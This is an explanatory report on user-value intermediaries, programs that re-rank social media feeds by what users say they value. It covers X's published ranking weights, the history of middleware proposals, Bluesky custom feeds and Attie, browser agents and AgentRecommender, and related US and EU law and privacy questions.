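# User-value intermediaries for platform recommenders: models that rank content by what the user says they value

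## What a user-value intermediary is and why people propose one

Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X each use software called a platform recommender to select and order the posts or videos in a user's feed. The recommender works mostly by predicting engagement, meaning reactions the company can measure, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. A user-value intermediary is a separate program between the user and the platform recommender. It stores a description of what the user values and filters, re-orders or fetches content according to that description. The idea grew out of a 2020 proposal for "middleware", third-party software between platforms and their users. Intermediaries became much easier to build once large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could judge what a post contains from its text.

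### How a platform recommender picks a post

X, formerly Twitter, is a good example because the company has published much of its ranking code. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages that X and other large platforms typically share. The first retrieves candidate items using little compute, the second ranks them with a model that needs more compute, and the third reorders the results to meet other conditions, such as variety.

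When a user, Ana, opens the app, candidate posts come from two sources, according to the notes to X's code (X, 2026). One supplies recent posts from accounts Ana follows. The other searches all other posts. It represents Ana's history and each post as lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose lists best match hers. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts from accounts she has blocked and posts containing words she has muted. In 2023, Twitter said its system narrowed hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500 candidates per request.

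Next comes the ranking. A neural network takes Ana's past engagement and a candidate post, and outputs a probability for each of fifteen reactions, from liking the post to reporting it. The recommender multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \cdot P(\text{reaction}_i)$$

X released its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report for the news site SecurityLab, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. It also lists −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays the same positive figures from Business Insider.

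These weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will react, not a count of everyone's reactions. Some people wrongly concluded when the code came out that one report cancels 468 likes. A day after the release, X's developers added a note explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the score at all.

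The recommender now has two candidate posts to rank for Ana. Post A mocks a politician she dislikes, and Post B explains a planning decision in her town. The table uses X's weights and invented probabilities.

| Reaction | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 8% | 0.040 |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | 0.200 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
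| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2% | −0.086 | 0.05% | −0.022 |
| Score | | | 0.174 | | 0.103 |

Ana is twice as likely to like the explanation, but the mockery ranks higher because she is eight times as likely to reply to it and a reply counts ten times as much as a like.

The last stage adjusts the scores. Antipov reports that it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author, applies a smaller factor to each further post by the same author, and moves similar posts apart in a separate step. If Ana follows the author of post B but not the author of post A, post A's score falls to 0.130, which is still higher than post B's.

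X sets the weights. Ana influences the score through the probabilities, which the network computes from her past actions. The published code also has gaps. Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Messing wrote in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that the 2023 release appeared "highly redacted" and incomplete.

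### What an intermediary changes

Ana installs an intermediary and tells it that she wants more explanation of local affairs and fewer insults. The intermediary has four parts. Content access provides the posts to rank, whether the program rewrites the page in her browser, queries the platform's official interface or runs a feed on an open network. A value model stores what she asked for. In this case the model is two value weights, +1 for explanation and −1 for insult, but it could also be a written profile or a trained predictor. A scorer, usually a large language model, gives each post value labels, which are numbers for how strongly the post expresses each value. A ranking rule uses the labels and weights to order the posts.

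Suppose the scorer gives post A 0.2 for explanation and 0.9 for insult, and post B 0.9 and 0. Multiplying and adding as before gives post A −0.7 and post B 0.9, so post B now ranks above post A. The calculation doesn't use Ana's likelihood of replying.

Both systems use a weighted sum. X applies its weights to actions it expects Ana to take, while the intermediary applies hers to properties of posts that she has named. Whether this gives her better control depends on the accuracy of the scorer, which may miss irony, and on whether the weights express what she meant. It also depends on the inventory, the set of items available to rank. A program that only re-ranks has to use the inventory X has already assembled by predicted engagement, so if X never retrieved the best account of the planning decision, no value weight will bring it up.

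Lazar and colleagues divide the work slightly differently. Their design has a representation of preferences that the user can inspect and correct, a process for finding candidates, and a reasoning component that ranks them. It adds a record of recent feed content to track how varied the topics have been and which themes recur. They describe a modest architecture, in which a language model scores items inside an otherwise ordinary pipeline, and an ambitious one, in which the model acts as an agent that decides when to search the web, fetch new items or revise the preference profile.

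### What people value, what they say and what they do

A value here is a quality or purpose that someone wants the feed to serve across many posts, such as explanation, civility, or news of friends. A preference is a narrower choice of one option over another. A person's preferences can look quite different depending on where one looks for them.

Ana replies to mocking posts whenever they appear, so her revealed preference seems to be for seeing them. Her stated preference, if someone asks her, is to see fewer. Lazar and colleagues define a considered preference as what someone would choose with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. They note that many users complain about how morally heated online debate is but still engage with outrage. In the moment, they suggest, people may underestimate the cumulative harm, lack a good alternative or give in to impulse.

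Considered preference seems the right target, but nobody can observe it directly, and stated preference is an imperfect substitute. A user may ban politics from her feed after a bad evening and then miss a vote about her own street. People also struggle to describe an interest before they have seen an example of it. But the case for intermediaries requires only that statements contain some information that behaviour leaves out, not that statements are right and behaviour is wrong. That information plausibly includes concern for other people. For example, someone may want public debate that supports democratic decisions, but Lazar and colleagues observe that no individual action on a platform would signal this commitment.

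### Feeds by date, mute lists and platform settings

Users already have some ways to resist a recommender, and an intermediary differs from each of them. A reverse-chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The rule is easy to understand and requires no predictions about the user. But the feed has no model of what the user values, so the user has to do all the sorting. Lazar and colleagues argue that such feeds become unmanageable as the number of followed accounts grows. Recent posts bury slightly older ones that matter more to a conversation, which is a particular nuisance for people in different time zones.

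A mute list records what the user doesn't want to see, but only as a set of words or accounts. X applies it before scoring posts. If Ana mutes the politician's name, she loses the mockery and also every sober report that names him. She also can't use a mute list to ask for "more explanation", because it can't raise a post's ranking.

Platform settings come closest. When Ana taps "not interested", she supplies evidence to X's own model of her, and X decides how broadly to apply it. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) observe in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* that users can choose whom to follow and reject individual items but have little other proactive control. They must rely on the platform to infer any broader preferences. Even if a company adds richer controls, it still decides what each one does.

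### From middleware to attention guardians

Proposals to open up the feed are older than current language models, and Hogg and colleagues list several. The technology writer Mike Masnick called for "protocols, not platforms", meaning social media that runs on shared technical standards instead of inside single companies. Daphne Keller, now at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, wrote in 2019 about the idea of Facebook letting outside providers curate its news feed. The Gobo project offered "lenses" that filtered and sorted posts from the large networks to show, for example, cute animals or professional news.

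The Stanford Working Group on Platform Scale, led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, brought the word "middleware" to a wider public in 2020. The group proposed "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". Its main worry was the power that a few private companies held by organising the news and opinion people saw. It wanted a variety of competing intermediaries to take over decisions about fact-checking, hate speech and misinformation.

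Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) gives only one example, NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news sources, so this was still far from an existing industry. Fukuyama raised the platforms' objection that only they could build AI able to sort their content in time, and replied that nobody would know until someone tried. He also acknowledged that consumer demand might be too small to sustain a business, in which case the government might have to make platforms share advertising revenue. Critics objected that some providers would deliberately spread fake news. Fukuyama accepted that they might, but his aim was to reduce the platforms' power to amplify, not to create a new authority to remove falsehoods from political debate.

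Hogg and colleagues, whose paper came out of an April 2024 symposium, narrowed the term "middleware" to open third-party services that users can choose and combine. They imagine people subscribing to feeds from the New York Times, Fox News or a local church without needing to understand how the provider sorts content. Such a subscription replaces one editor with another whom the user trusts more. Building an intermediary with a value model is harder, because the model has to represent one particular person's values. This intermediary is a kind of middleware if a third party runs it, but users may also run it themselves.

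Lazar (2024) describes that more personal version in *Frontier AI Ethics* under the name "Attention Guardians". These would be language model agents that learn someone's preferences and values by talking with her about them, then recommend and filter content on her behalf. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks earlier middleware failed because it still relied on behavioural data held by platforms, so it could never become independent enough of them.

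SimClusters, an older component of Twitter's recommender, illustrates this reliance. As Twitter explained in 2023, the method divided users into about 145,000 overlapping communities and described each post by its current popularity within each community. It computes this description from a record of who liked the post across the whole network, without using the post's content. An outsider without that record cannot compute the description.

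A large language model removes this obstacle. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, then train it further to follow instructions. Given a post and a description of a value, the model can estimate how well the post fits that value, even if nobody has reacted to the post yet. Lazar grants that training consumes vast amounts of data, but argues that once it ends, the model can assess content without continuing to observe what everyone is doing. The model still has to learn what Ana values from her words or behaviour, but it doesn't need the behaviour of millions of strangers to determine what a post is about.

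Fukuyama's technical doubt is therefore much weaker now, because a small organisation can build on a capable model that someone else has trained. Cost is still a concern. Twitter ran its recommendation pipeline about five billion times a day, in under 1.5 seconds on average. Lazar and colleagues accept that language models remain less efficient than recommenders that engineers have refined for two decades, but they expect falling prices to close most of the gap.

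### The case against present recommenders

Lazar and colleagues also give the fullest argument for user-value intermediaries. They argue that current recommenders have four connected faults. A system that learns what posts are like from how people react to them must log reactions continuously and on a large scale, which they regard as mass surveillance. This logging in turn concentrates power, because more users produce more data, which improves recommendations and attracts still more users, until a few firms control the attention of billions. Because the data record behaviour, the system captures revealed preferences and misses considered ones, a fault they call narrow behaviourism. And because the system learns from quick, automatic reactions and offers few ways to correct it, it weakens what they call attentional agency, a person's capacity to direct her attention deliberately and for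 reasons.

Lazar and colleagues concede that it is disputed whether recommenders cause the abuse, misinformation and polarisation associated with social media. Some scholars blame the way people communicate instead, and the paper describes the rigorous evidence as mixed. Lazar and colleagues therefore claim only that the four faults are objectionable in themselves and that a different design could avoid them. An experiment that found no effect of feeds on polarisation would not refute this argument, but it is also no reason to expect that intermediaries would make public debate calmer or better informed.

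How much the four charges support an intermediary depends on what kind it is. The most ambitious kind the paper describes is an agent that searches blogs, preprint servers and several social networks, leaving the user with little need for any platform's feed. Ana's program only re-orders her feed. X still records what she does there and uses those records to choose the candidates, so the surveillance continues and X keeps the advantage it gets from its data. Her program most clearly addresses narrow behaviourism, because it takes instructions in words.

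Attentional agency is harder to judge. Lazar and colleagues note that usually only a small minority of people use the controls that platforms provide. They cite this to support their criticism, but it also counts against their remedy, because most people may not want such control. They take this concern seriously, concede that there is "no easy solution", and leave interface designers to balance the user's effort against ease of use.

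The paper acknowledges that the same technology could serve technology companies rather than users. Agents that mediate everything a person does online might give these companies finer control over her than they have now, and commercial incentives might lead firms to add language models to the surveillance-based pipelines they already run. X has done something close to this. According to X, the network that ranks its "For You" feed is adapted from its Grok-1 language model and predicts likes, replies and other reactions from each user's engagement history.

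## Reaching the platform's content: technical positions and legal permission

Ana's program can rank only the posts it can access. A developer can put the program in her web browser, on an open network where anyone may publish a feed, behind an interface the platform provides, or inside an AI agent that uses the site as a person would. This choice limits what Ana can ask for, even before anyone has built a value model, and determines whether the program works in phone apps.

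| Position | What it can see | What it can change | How it usually fails | Phone apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Posts the page has loaded | Order and appearance of those posts | The company changes its page | No |
| Feed service on an open protocol | All public posts on the network | Content and order of its own feed | Its maker runs out of time or money | Yes |
| Ranking service behind a platform interface | Whatever the platform sends | Order, if the platform displays it | The platform restricts or closes the interface | Yes, if the platform builds it in |
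| Browsing agent | Any page the user can open | Which pages it opens, and the selection it shows her | It is slow, makes mistakes or gets blocked | Only in its own browser or app |

### Re-ordering the page in the browser

A browser extension is a program that can read and alter the pages a browser displays. When Ana opens X on her laptop, X's servers send a batch of posts and the page lays them out. The extension copies the text of each post, gets value labels from the scorer and rearranges the page, all without X's cooperation. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) attributes the popularity of this approach to platforms' lack of incentive to rank by anything other than engagement. Anyone who wants a different objective has to apply it after the platform has delivered the feed.

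That timing is also the main weakness. The extension has no access to the candidates that X rejected or to the probabilities X used to order the rest. It can load more of the feed to get a larger pool, but then Ana has to wait. Alexandria, a research extension that re-ranks feeds by values the user picks, collects about 70 posts and takes 5 to 10 seconds.

Extensions also break easily, because they find posts by looking for particular structures in the page's code. When the company redesigns the page, Ana sees the platform's ranking again until the developer updates the extension. The extension doesn't work in the platform's phone app, since phone operating systems stop one app from altering another's screen. Some mobile browsers accept extensions, so Ana could read X's website there with her own ranking instead of using the app.

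### Publishing a feed on an open protocol

Bluesky is a short-post network much like X, but it runs on the AT Protocol, a published set of technical rules that other developers can build on. Since 2023 it has let outsiders supply "custom feeds". The protocol's developer guide, *Custom Feeds*, describes what happens when a user opens one. Bluesky's server sends a request to the feed maker's server, signed with the user's key so that the feed maker knows who the user is. The feed maker's server returns a list of post identifiers. Bluesky's server then fills in the text, pictures, names and like counts and sends the feed to the user's app.

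The feed maker can produce the list by any method and can return a different list to each user. A custom feed could therefore keep a value model for every subscriber. Because Bluesky's server assembles the result, the feed appears among the user's other feeds with nothing extra to install. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) lists official apps for iOS, Android and the web, so custom feeds also work in phone apps, where browser extensions do not.

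They also have a far larger inventory. The guide recommends that feed makers subscribe to the "firehose", a live stream of every record published on the network, and adds that most feeds can delete posts after 48 hours. But a larger inventory takes more computation to score. An extension has to label 70 posts, whereas a feed service that judged everything with a language model would have to label every post published on the network. The service can first filter the stream by keywords or a list of accounts, but then the value model can rank only the posts that pass this crude filter.

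For a long time, feed makers had less behavioural data than Bluesky itself. One developer of feed-building tools told Zhou and colleagues that Bluesky's own Discover feed collects clicks and views that outsiders cannot. A feed creator in the same study said that Bluesky had recently begun sending feed developers the same detailed data it uses for Discover, and the developer guide now describes an optional channel for likes, reposts, shares and other interactions. Limited behavioural data matters less for a ranker that reads posts and applies stated values than for one that predicts reactions, but it still makes it harder for the maker to tell whether subscribers are getting what they asked for.

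The best account of how this works in practice comes from Zhou and colleagues, who interviewed 24 feed creators and two tool developers and collected data on 88,302 custom feeds in January 2026. Most of the feeds were simple. Of the 24 creators, 21 used third-party building tools, and nearly all selected posts by matching keywords or hashtags, sometimes with a list of approved accounts. Only one had built a feed that differed from user to user. Several creators struggled with the pattern-matching expressions the tools rely on, and some said they avoided touching their settings for fear of breaking a filter they didn't fully understand.

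Take-up was also small. Bluesky does not publish who has subscribed to a feed, so the researchers counted the users who had publicly liked it. Of the 49,069 feeds with at least one like, the median had 3, the most popular had 50,757, and only 121 had more than 1,000. An earlier count, *Bluesky* (2024), found that 139,000 of 5 million users, or just under 3%, had ever liked a custom feed. Both counts miss people who use a feed without liking it. Poor signposting may explain some of the low take-up, since creators complained that new users didn't know custom feeds existed and that Bluesky's directory still showed the same popular feeds as two years earlier.

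Volunteers do most of the work. The developer of one tool that hosts thousands of feeds said that about 150 sponsors used to cover most of its server bill but no longer do. Another creator had to rebuild his service to handle a million people during a major event. Outsiders have permission to run a ranker on an open protocol, but they have to find the time, skill and servers themselves.

As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study, a personalised "For You" feed run by an outside developer became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. They read this as a sign that the open system reproduces the centralised feeds it was meant to replace. It also shows that an outsider can run a personalised ranker on Bluesky, which would not be possible on a closed platform, and attract more users than any keyword feed.

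### Attie

Bluesky's own answer to the skill problem is Attie, an app in which users describe the posts they want to see in ordinary language and a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) builds the feed. Jay Graber, Bluesky's former chief executive and now its chief innovation officer, announced it in a post on The Liquid Frontier. According to The Indian Express' *Bluesky introduces Attie* (2026), the agent uses Anthropic's Claude models, and people sign in with their Bluesky account. The agent can read their public Bluesky activity, so it may already have some idea of their interests when the conversation begins.

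Ana could ask Attie for explanations of planning decisions in her town without using the expressions that confused the feed creators. Her feed would draw on public posts from the whole network, but for now she would get it in a separate app. Bluesky has said it wants to bring Attie into its main app, but in September 2026 Zhou and colleagues described it as still in beta and unavailable there. Graber's announcement includes no measurements of how closely the feeds match what users describe.

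UA.News' *Bluesky expands Attie for creating websites and games with AI*, which relays a TechCrunch report of October 2026, says that Attie can now also build polls, games and websites, and that users will be able to connect models they choose. Letting users swap the model would reduce their dependence on Bluesky's choice of scorer. But Bluesky still runs the app and most of the network beneath it. Its servers held 98.9% of users' data in 2024, according to an earlier analysis that Zhou and colleagues cite. Attie is therefore an intermediary run by a platform company, though rivals can use the same network on similar terms.

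### Connecting through the platform, or browsing for the user

Under the 2020 middleware proposal, the platform itself would connect to outside ranking services. X would send Ana's candidates to a service she had chosen, the service would return an order, and X's app would display it. The service could receive far more than an extension sees, perhaps every candidate that X scores, along with the predicted reactions. It would work on phones from launch. Zhou and colleagues describe a milder version from a system called Compass, in which the platform's algorithm does the large-scale personalisation and users add light adjustments.

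The intermediary depends on the platform, which decides which candidates to send, what to charge, how quickly the service must answer and whether to keep the interface open. In early 2023 Twitter shut out third-party apps that displayed its feed and ended free access to its developer interface. Tools built on that access had to pay, scale back or close. A feed service on the AT Protocol faces less of this risk because other companies can operate the same protocol. Nearly all users are on Bluesky's servers, however, so this protection is still largely theoretical.

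A browsing agent can reach a platform's content without the platform providing an interface for it. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a browser called Comet, whose assistant can carry out tasks on websites. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a case discussed below, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Such an agent could scroll through Ana's feed, search X for the planning committee, open the council's website and the local newspaper, and bring back ten items worth reading. This resembles the ambitious architecture that Lazar and colleagues describe.

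The agent can reach more content than a model in any other position, because it can open whatever Ana can open, including posts from private accounts that have accepted her as a follower. But each step takes a screenshot, a model's judgement and a page load, so a search that a recommender finishes in a second may take minutes. Websites can also try to detect and block the agent, as Amazon did with Comet. The agent's activity may also distort the platform's data about Ana. If it opens forty posts in her account and rejects thirty, X still records all forty as posts she looked at. On a phone, the agent can work in its own browser and show Ana its selection there, but it can't rearrange the X app.

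### What re-ranking cannot add

Suppose an extension has collected 270 posts from Ana's feed, she sees 20 of them, and 4 of the 270 explain local affairs. If the extension picked 20 posts at random, it would show her 0.3 such posts on average. With a perfect scorer and a large enough value weight it would show her all 4. Raising the weight further changes nothing, because the other 16 places have to go to posts that explain nothing about local affairs. In general, if $m$ of the collected posts express a value and the feed shows $k$, then

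$$\text{most posts expressing the value} = \min(m, k)$$

Going from 0.3 to 4 would be a real improvement, and Ana might be satisfied with it. But to fill all 20 places at the same rate, the extension would need to collect about 1,350 posts, close to the number that Twitter's pipeline ranked per request in 2023. With a pool of 70 posts, as in Alexandria, it would fill one place on average.

The limit is usually less of a problem when Ana wants to see less of something. If 60 of the 270 posts contain insults, 210 remain, which is plenty to fill a feed of 20. An extension can therefore do much more about "fewer insults" than about "more explanation", unless the feed is already full of explanation. In experiments on re-ranked feeds, a weak result for a value people wanted more of may reflect a shortage of suitable posts rather than a bad value model.

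Ana can add to the available content by following the council and two local reporters. Software can also add content if it is allowed to look beyond the first list.

### Following the platform's own recommendations

*AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) proposes a way to reach items beyond the supplied list without access to the platform's database. Many sites show related items on each item's page, such as YouTube's "Up next" or Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought", and a program can follow these links from one item to the next.

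The user first states a requirement in words, for example that a list of ten films should include five older and five newer ones. The program reads the ten recommendations on the current page and gives their titles to a language model together with the requirement. The model picks one title whose page seems likely to recommend films that help meet the requirement. If the list is full of action films and the user wants variety, it might pick the one horror film, because that film's page will probably recommend more horror. The program opens the chosen page in the background, adds its ten recommendations to the pool and asks the model to choose again. After a fixed number of rounds, eight in the main experiments, the model selects the final ten from the pool. Eight rounds can expand a pool of 10 items to as many as 90, fewer if the lists overlap.

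Sato tested the method on three public datasets: MovieLens 1M (3,883 films), LastFM (1,052 music artists after filtering) and Amazon Home and Kitchen (23,927 products). For each dataset, he sampled 100 users and started from the last item each user had interacted with. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna, received only titles or names. Sato removed the release years from the film titles, so the model had to estimate each film's age without them.

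The comparison system was iAgent, an earlier language model agent that stands between a user and a recommender and re-orders what the recommender supplies.

| Requirement for a list of ten | Platform's list | iAgent | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films: five from before 1990, five from 1990 or later | 0% of lists | 0% | 68% |
| Films: number of different genres | 5.51 | 5.51 | 8.94 |
| Artists: number of different genres | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.34 |
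| Products: five under $19.99, five at or above it | 16% of lists | 16% | 64% |

The middle columns are identical because each test measures which ten items are in the list, and iAgent only changed the order of the same ten. The table clearly demonstrates the inventory limit, but it provides little evidence of how AgentRecommender compares with a re-ranker that has a bigger pool. A harder test would have given iAgent 90 items from the start, or opened eight related pages at random to see how much the model's choices contribute.

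The experiments also leave out several things Ana would care about. Sato built the "platform" himself, using a standard method that recommends items with similar interaction histories, so no live site could slow down or block the requests. The requirements concerned age, genre and price, which a model can often guess from a title, but it would have to read a post to judge whether the post explains something or insults someone. Sato reports no measure of whether the final items stayed relevant to the starting one. He argues that they should, since none is more than eight steps away, and suggests telling the model to require relevance. He also says the search could begin from a personal feed instead of an item page, but he didn't test this.

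The procedure as described needs eight extra page requests and nine model decisions for every recommendation list. Someone who opened 50 item pages in a day would generate 400 additional requests. Fewer may be enough, because a single extra request gave a large gain over the platform's list in all four tests. More requests generally helped further, except on Amazon, where success levelled off at around 60%. Sato attributes this to the difficulty of guessing prices from product names, so the scorer was the limit there and a bigger inventory could not help.

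AgentRecommender builds on several earlier programs by the same researcher. PrivateWalk and PrivateRank introduced the idea of a recommender that a user runs against a platform's own recommendations, but they either needed too many requests or gave poor results. *Towards Principled User-side Recommender Systems* (Sato, 2022) introduced Consul, the first practical version. RecCycle then eliminated the extra requests by reusing recommendations that the browser had stored during ordinary use, and Sato suggests doing the same with AgentRecommender. All these earlier programs needed a label for every item, such as its popularity or political leaning, and ordinary users couldn't easily produce the labels if the site didn't publish them. In AgentRecommender, the language model supplies them, just as it supplies value labels for Ana's posts.

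### What the courts have decided

A platform that dislikes an intermediary can block it, close its users' accounts or sue. The most important recent ruling concerns shopping. As Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) recount, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the Comet assistant's use of Amazon's store. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. A district court found the question close but granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the assistant from the store while the case went on.

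On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, cancelled the injunction. The deciding question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers, so the court traced how the machines communicate. Ana's browser, on her own machine, fetches the page from Amazon. The assistant sends a picture of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction that the assistant carries out on the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user gains access, with the assistant's help, and that a tool, however advanced, cannot be what accesses a computer.

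The judges also worried that, under Amazon's argument, shoppers who asked Perplexity to access Amazon's computers through Comet might be liable for helping it break in. The same statute defines a crime, and courts resolve unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and two civil liberties organisations had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.

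An intermediary's legal position depends heavily on which computer makes the request. An extension that reads a page in Ana's browser and sends the text elsewhere for scoring is structured much like Comet, as is AgentRecommender when it opens related pages from the user's machine. A company that logged in to X from its own servers with Ana's password would get little help from the ruling, and Wilson Sonsini advise operators to avoid such direct connections.

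The court limited its decision to "access" under the hacking statute and to this assistant on Amazon's site. It left open claims under contract, tort and copyright law, including claims based on the ban on getting around technical protections. The decision doesn't stop websites from blocking agents. The lawsuit continues, and Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon is "evaluating [its] next steps". For now, the ruling removes one serious legal threat to certain designs, but it gives no intermediary a right to a platform's content.

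*Zuckerman v. Meta* dealt more directly with feeds. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a browser extension that would empty a user's Facebook news feed by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages. Facebook had threatened the maker of a similar earlier tool, and in 2024 Zuckerman asked a federal court in California to declare in advance that he would not be liable. The case ended without an answer to that question.

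His argument rested on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which is best known for protecting platforms from liability for what users post. Subsection (c)(2)(B) also protects those who provide "the technical means to restrict access" to objectionable material. EFF, ACLU and CDT's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024) used the law's findings, policy statements and legislative history to argue that Congress meant to protect tools that give users more control. In November 2024 the judge dismissed the case because Zuckerman had not yet built the extension, which left the dispute too hypothetical to decide.

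Even a victory might have covered only part of what Ana wants. Meeting her request for "fewer insults" restricts access to something she finds objectionable, but meeting her request for "more explanation" raises some posts above others, and a program that fetches new material restricts nothing. Although a court could treat re-ordering as a mild form of restriction, since users rarely read what falls to the bottom of a feed, the statute's wording fits a filter much better than a recommender.

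### What legislation gives the user

A right to connect an outside ranker would have to come from legislation, but the most relevant laws mostly regulate other things. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer for each recommender at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

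Both articles give Ana a choice among the platform's own feeds. Platforms have weakened even that choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, ruling in summary proceedings, ordered Meta to stop returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another on Facebook or Instagram. Article 38 also differs in aim from a user-value intermediary. It offers Ana a feed that isn't based on a profile of her, while she wants one that uses a better description of what she values and is run by someone she chose.

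The American ACCESS Act would go further, but it is still a bill. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2019, and members of Congress have since reintroduced it in several versions. The original text would require large platforms to maintain interfaces through which a user could appoint a "custodial third-party agent" to manage her interactions, content and account settings. This could cover a program that mutes, unfollows and sorts on Ana's behalf. But the program would have only the powers Ana has herself, so it might still be unable to reach candidates that X never showed her.

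Utah's Digital Choice Act, signed in March 2025 and effective 1 July 2026, is narrower. It requires social media companies to provide open interfaces through which users can share their personal data, including their connections to other people, with other services. A service that received Ana's data this way could learn about her interests or rebuild her network elsewhere. The Act doesn't require X to send the service its candidates or to display them in the order the service returns. It gives Ana more than a choice among X's own settings, mainly by letting her take her data to a competitor.

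### Other people's posts

These access rights face an objection that Daphne Keller raised in "The Future of Platform Power", her 2021 article on making middleware work. Ana can agree to let an intermediary read her feed, but the feed consists of other people's posts. A friend who shares news of an illness with his 60 accepted followers has agreed to let Ana read the post, but not to let a company she hired copy, label and keep it.

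This kind of access grew quickly on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz whose data reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The quiz could also collect information about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Since then, platforms have been able to cite privacy when refusing outsiders access, often with some justification, even when the refusal also protects their business.

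The problem is more serious for some positions than for others. Most Bluesky posts are public by design, so a custom feed reads what anyone could read, although people who post in public may still dislike having a stranger's model label them. UA.News reports that Bluesky is testing support for private data and plans to launch it by the end of 2026, so less of its content could be public in future. Extensions and browsing agents have the harder problem because they see Ana's feed while she is logged in. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, and a screenshot of Ana's feed includes her friends' posts.

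One reply is for the intermediary's maker to deliver a program that runs where the posts already are. If it runs on Ana's laptop or phone, a small language model can label the posts and apply her weights, and her friend's news stays on a device that was already allowed to show it. The platform could also run the program on its own servers, in a sealed environment that lets out only the final order. This would suit a ranking service behind a platform interface, because the service could rank thousands of candidates, including private posts, without its maker reading any of them.

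Both versions have drawbacks. A model small enough for a phone will probably misjudge irony and context more often than a large one, and it uses the phone's battery. If the platform runs the program, Ana has to trust that the company she wanted to get away from will run it faithfully and supply an honest set of candidates. The maker would also find it harder to fix mistakes, since it could not see the posts the program had ranked badly. For most extensions, the on-device version looks more realistic because it needs no agreement from the platform and improves as small models improve, though it does not enlarge the inventory.

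## Asking users what they value

Once a program can read Ana's posts, it needs a value model to rank them by, and the most direct way to get one is to ask her. She could fill in a questionnaire, move sliders, pick from a list of named values, write an instruction, answer a language model's questions, or correct the program when it misjudges a post. A questionnaire takes a few minutes before she sees anything, while corrections take a few seconds each but she has to keep making them for as long as she uses the feed.

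Platforms already use very short questionnaires. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) explains that platforms ask some users whether a post was worth their time, then train models to predict the answer for other posts and people. The user can answer with one tap, but the company chooses the question. Psychologists' questionnaires, such as those based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, cover a much wider range of values. However, they ask about life in general, and someone who ranks family security first may not want to read posts about home security.

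### Choosing from a library of values

Alexandria, the research extension for X, offers 78 named values with a slider for each. To compile the list in *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) began with 145 values from six published frameworks. Three come from general psychology: Rokeach's value survey, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The other three cover values for recommender systems, values of Reddit communities and values that users of the Chinese social network Weibo create together.

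Two researchers then removed every value that a scorer could not look for in a single post, which left 111. They cut "Control over your recommender" because it describes a platform, "Diversity of content" because it describes a whole feed, and "Personal preferences" because it depends too much on the individual. The team removed references to particular platforms from the definitions and had a language model label posts from the feeds of 100 X users. When two values tended to appear in the same posts (a correlation of 0.6 or more), the team merged them and kept whichever came first. This left 78 values, and fewer than 3% of the posts expressed none of them.

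Merging values that occur together is practical, but two values can appear in the same posts and still mean different things. A user who wants only one of them can no longer choose it separately, which Kolluri and colleagues accept to keep the list manageable. The first cut probably matters more to Ana. She can ask for informative posts but not for a varied feed, because no single post can be varied in that sense.

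A new user first sees five of the 78 values: "A World at Peace", "Education and Entertainment", "Knowledge, Informativeness", "Appreciation" and "Collectivism". The researchers sorted the library into five groups by the similarity of the definitions and took the most central value from each. The user asks for more or less of each value, or ignores it. The extension then suggests ten more, favouring values similar to those the user wanted more of and different from those they wanted less of. After that, the user can browse the full list and set each value's slider from 0.1 to 1 in either direction. The extension uses these weights to score posts in the same way as Ana's program.

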